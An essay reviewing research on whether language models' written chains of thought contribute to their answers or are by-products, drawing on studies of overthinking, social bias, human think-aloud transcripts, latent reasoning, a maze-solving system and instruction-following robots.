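Human psychology seems to be a good guide to where chains of thought fail. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 from earlier research on other tasks. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier results, and no sample had a greater average loss than their own 50. Their results come from only six tasks, so they are less independent than that figure suggests, but the difference is large.

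The results support the argument less than they seem to. GPT-4o's success with the letter strings when it answered without written reasoning does show that a model can have an ability that its written reasoning fails to express. But writing out a chain of thought lowered its score, which could happen only if the text affected the answer. If the text merely translated reasoning that took place elsewhere, it should have made no difference to the score.

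### Other ways to think too much

Liu and colleagues used models from 2024. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) tested a related idea on newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. Some psychologists think people absorb stereotypes the same way they absorb the patterns in letter strings, by noticing which things tend to occur together. If written reasoning disrupts this kind of knowledge in general, it should also weaken a model's stereotyped associations.

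The models matched words about careers and families with names such as "Ben" and "Julia". A model scored 1 if it gave every career word to Ben and every family word to Julia, 0 if it showed no preference, and −1 if it reversed the stereotype. Across 15 stereotypes, Claude's average fell from 0.589 to 0.181 with its reasoning mode on, and OpenAI's fell from 0.413 with GPT-4.1 to 0.130 with o3. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed.

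Apsel and Jones then tested words with no social content. "Cause" is neutral but usually appears near bad things, such as damage or illness, while "restore" usually appears near good ones. Reasoning did not weaken these associations. If words generally interfered with intuition, reasoning should have affected both these associations and the social ones, so it seems more likely that some models use their reasoning to apply what they have learned about avoiding prejudice. This counts against the simplest human explanation of the result with letter strings, but doesn't overturn the result itself.

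Other recent studies find that models can reason for too long:

- In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), models had to work out what people in a story believed. Long deliberation went with wrong answers, and limiting its length helped. Models also tended to start from the listed options and look for a justification.
- On the common-sense questions in *BrainBench* (2026), extra thinking helped when a model had to look past the literal wording. On some trick questions, it gave the model a chance to abandon a first answer that was right.
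- *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a system that could run code or search the web. When it reasoned first, it sometimes did a calculation in its text and got it wrong instead of running the code, or decided that a document was out of reach without trying to open it.

These models may do worse for a more ordinary reason than the golfer who putts worse when she watches her swing. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) discusses one such reason, which is that errors build up from step to step. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and the model never corrects a mistake, a chain of 20 steps will be free of errors 82% of the time, and a chain of 200 steps only 13% of the time. The paper attributes more of the problem to limits on how much of the text a model can attend to. Either problem could also affect someone adding up a long column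 of figures, and that would not show that the person's real arithmetic was wordless.

### Human and model transcripts side by side

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning*, the study with 1,346 human transcripts, also compared them with 450 model traces on the same 30 problems. GPT-4.1 searched each transcript and trace for 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or working backwards from a goal. It scored each element as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2), and the researchers adjusted the scores for length. Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, and 25 of the 28 were more common there. The exceptions included awareness of one's circumstances and awareness of one's own knowledge and abilities.

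In one problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts. A participant said that the delays hurt because prompt replies were how they stayed connected, and that they might have to reconsider the friendship. Olmo-3-7B also diagnosed a mismatch in communication styles, but it used 744 words where the participant used 285, and it wrote about the situation "the user described".

The higher scores don't show that the models reasoned more thoroughly. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* points out that people leave practised steps unsaid, so their transcripts probably understate their reasoning. The difference in scores between right and wrong answers is more informative. People's transcripts averaged 1.81 for logical coherence when the answer was right and 1.02 when it was wrong. For models, the gap was only 0.18. The share of a model's trace spent checking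 individual steps did fall by 71% when the answer was wrong, so a reader may be able to spot an error, but only by noticing that checks are missing.

The scores come from a language model that looks for signs of each element in the text, and it may give fluent prose too much credit for coherence. Even so, the two kinds of record differ in practice. A person who loses track of their reasoning hesitates, contradicts themselves or says they are no good at this sort of problem, so the transcript shows roughly where something went wrong, while a model's text can stay fluent despite a similar gap in the reasoning.

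Models write too smoothly even when asked to imitate a struggling student. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used 630 remarks by ten students solving chemistry problems with a computer tutor. They gave GPT-4.1 a student's last remark and asked for the next one. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model wrote out a method for most of the problem. Its remarks followed from the previous ones much more closely than the students' did, and more so when it had more information about the problem. With that information, it estimated the students' chance of getting the next step right at 83% on average, while their actual success rate was about 36%.

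Borchers and colleagues suspect that models have learned from too many finished solutions, which leave out the hesitations. Their study shows that a plausible think-aloud transcript can come from a process quite unlike the one it appears to record, but it doesn't test how a model solves chemistry problems for itself.

De Varda and his colleague Evelina Fedorenko found a closer match. They gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem, and compared how long people took with how many tokens the models wrote. Problems that took people longer also took models more tokens, and the same was true of types of problem. Arithmetic was the least demanding for both people and models, and puzzles that require inferring how one coloured grid turns into another were the most demanding.

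This shows that models write more when a problem is harder for people, which is some evidence that the writing helps models solve problems. It is little evidence that models and people solve them in similar ways, because different processes can both take longer on harder problems. Token counts also don't measure the content of the tokens, so the match can't settle whether the reasoning is in the words. De Varda's evidence that it isn't is that models write nonsense before some correct answers. This shows that a model doesn't depend on every word, but it may still depend on the lines that make sense.

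### Mazes and robots

Some systems do work without written reasoning. In the version of latent reasoning tested in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, the model ends each round with the list of numbers it would normally use to choose a word, and takes that list as its next input without choosing one. It can therefore carry forward information that no single word would hold. Xie and Alanwar report that models reasoning in this way, or in images, have beaten written chains of thought on several tasks. But written reasoning helped the latent model learn its method, because researchers first trained it on written steps and then replaced those steps a few at a time.

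*TACIT*, the maze-solving system, never used words at all. Its author, Daniel Nobrega Medeiros, invokes Polanyi's tacit knowledge and compares the system to a chess grandmaster who sees a winning position before calculating. It starts with a picture of an unsolved maze and turns it into a picture with the route marked in red. Training used a million pairs of pictures and blends of the two:

x<sub>t</sub> = (1 − t)x<sub>0</sub> + t x<sub>1</sub>

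Here x<sub>0</sub> is the unsolved maze, x<sub>1</sub> is the solved one, and t runs from 0 to 1. At each value of t, the system learns to predict the direction of change, x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>0</sub>, which is zero for a wall and the change from white to red for a white square on the route. To solve a new maze, the system makes ten small changes in the directions it predicts.

Medeiros reports that the route stays invisible for the first 68% of this process, then appears along its whole length within the next 2%, which he likens to a "eureka" moment. The design could produce that effect without any insight. If the system predicts the right direction from the start, every square on the route fades from white to red at the same steady rate, so all the squares pass any fixed threshold for counting as red at the same moment.

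The system clearly solves problems without language, but few people would have expected mazes to need language. Its skill also depended on an ordinary search program, which explores a maze square by square and had worked out all the solutions the system learned from.

Robots offer a better test of what language contributes, because many of them receive instructions in words. Xie and Alanwar tested programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. If a robot in training sees a bowl beside a stove only when its job is to put the bowl on the stove, it can learn that job without using the instruction. When Xie and Alanwar gave robots a different instruction in scenes like this, one type of program never carried it out, although it succeeded 97% of the time in scenes where only the instruction identified the job. A second type carried out the changed instruction in 28%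 of trials and completed neither job in 42%.

The robots could ignore pictures too. When Xie and Alanwar added a visual tag that identified the task in every training scene, the program didn't learn to use it, because the instruction already specified the task. So whether a system uses words seems to depend on whether it could have done its training tasks without them. That is a reason to expect a model to rely on its written reasoning only for tasks it can't do in one pass.

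Xie and Alanwar argue more broadly that a system should use language to communicate but not to think, which is how they believe the brain works. Speech carries about 39 bits of information per second in every language they cite, a rate suited to human listeners, and machines have no such limit. This is a good reason to build systems that reason in other ways, but it isn't evidence that the text in existing models does nothing. They also acknowledge that reasoning without language would be harder for people to audit.

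### By-product or working part?

The case for calling written reasoning a by-product is strong even without the human analogy. Everything a model does, including finding the idea that rescues a proof, depends on its parameters, which no chain of thought contains. GPT-4o recognised patterns when it answered directly that it missed when it wrote out its reasoning. Twenty traces seem to have been enough to bring out mathematical ability that another model already had. Someone who had read every chain of thought a model ever wrote would know many of its results, but still couldn't do what the model does with a new problem.

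The argument for the opposite view is that some models lose an ability when their text is removed, as the small transformers did when researchers erased their working and they could only guess. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which models that wrote out their reasoning chose between gambles almost perfectly rationally. Without written reasoning, they chose erratically and sometimes ignored the probabilities. On such tasks, the parameters alone don't have the ability in any useful sense. The model and its text have it together, much like Feynman and his notes.

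Defenders of the by-product view can reply with a distinction that Ku and colleagues borrow from cognitive science, between competence (what a system can do) and performance (what it does under particular conditions). Someone who can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their head still knows how to multiply, and paper gives them room to use that knowledge. By the same reasoning, a chain of thought would give a model room to use an ability it already has.

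That reply is fair, but anyone who makes it accepts that the results on the paper are part of the calculation, and overlooks what writing can add to the silent ability. *Thinker* (2025) trained a small model to give a quick answer, check it, reason at length if it was wrong, and then write a short summary of the reasoning. Its quick answers to mathematics problems were right 26.75% of the time, compared with 24.84% when training left out the summaries. The difference is small and comes from a single model, but we would expect it if some of the written reasoning had turned into something like intuition, as a learner driver's instructions to herself do.

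The two views can therefore both be right about the same chain of thought, and human skill doesn't show which is right. A better test would be to give a weak model the first half of a strong model's solution. If the weak model then finishes the problem, the text supplied most of what that model lacked. If it goes wrong at the next hard choice, the strong model's advantage lay in how it would have made that choice, which it had not written down.
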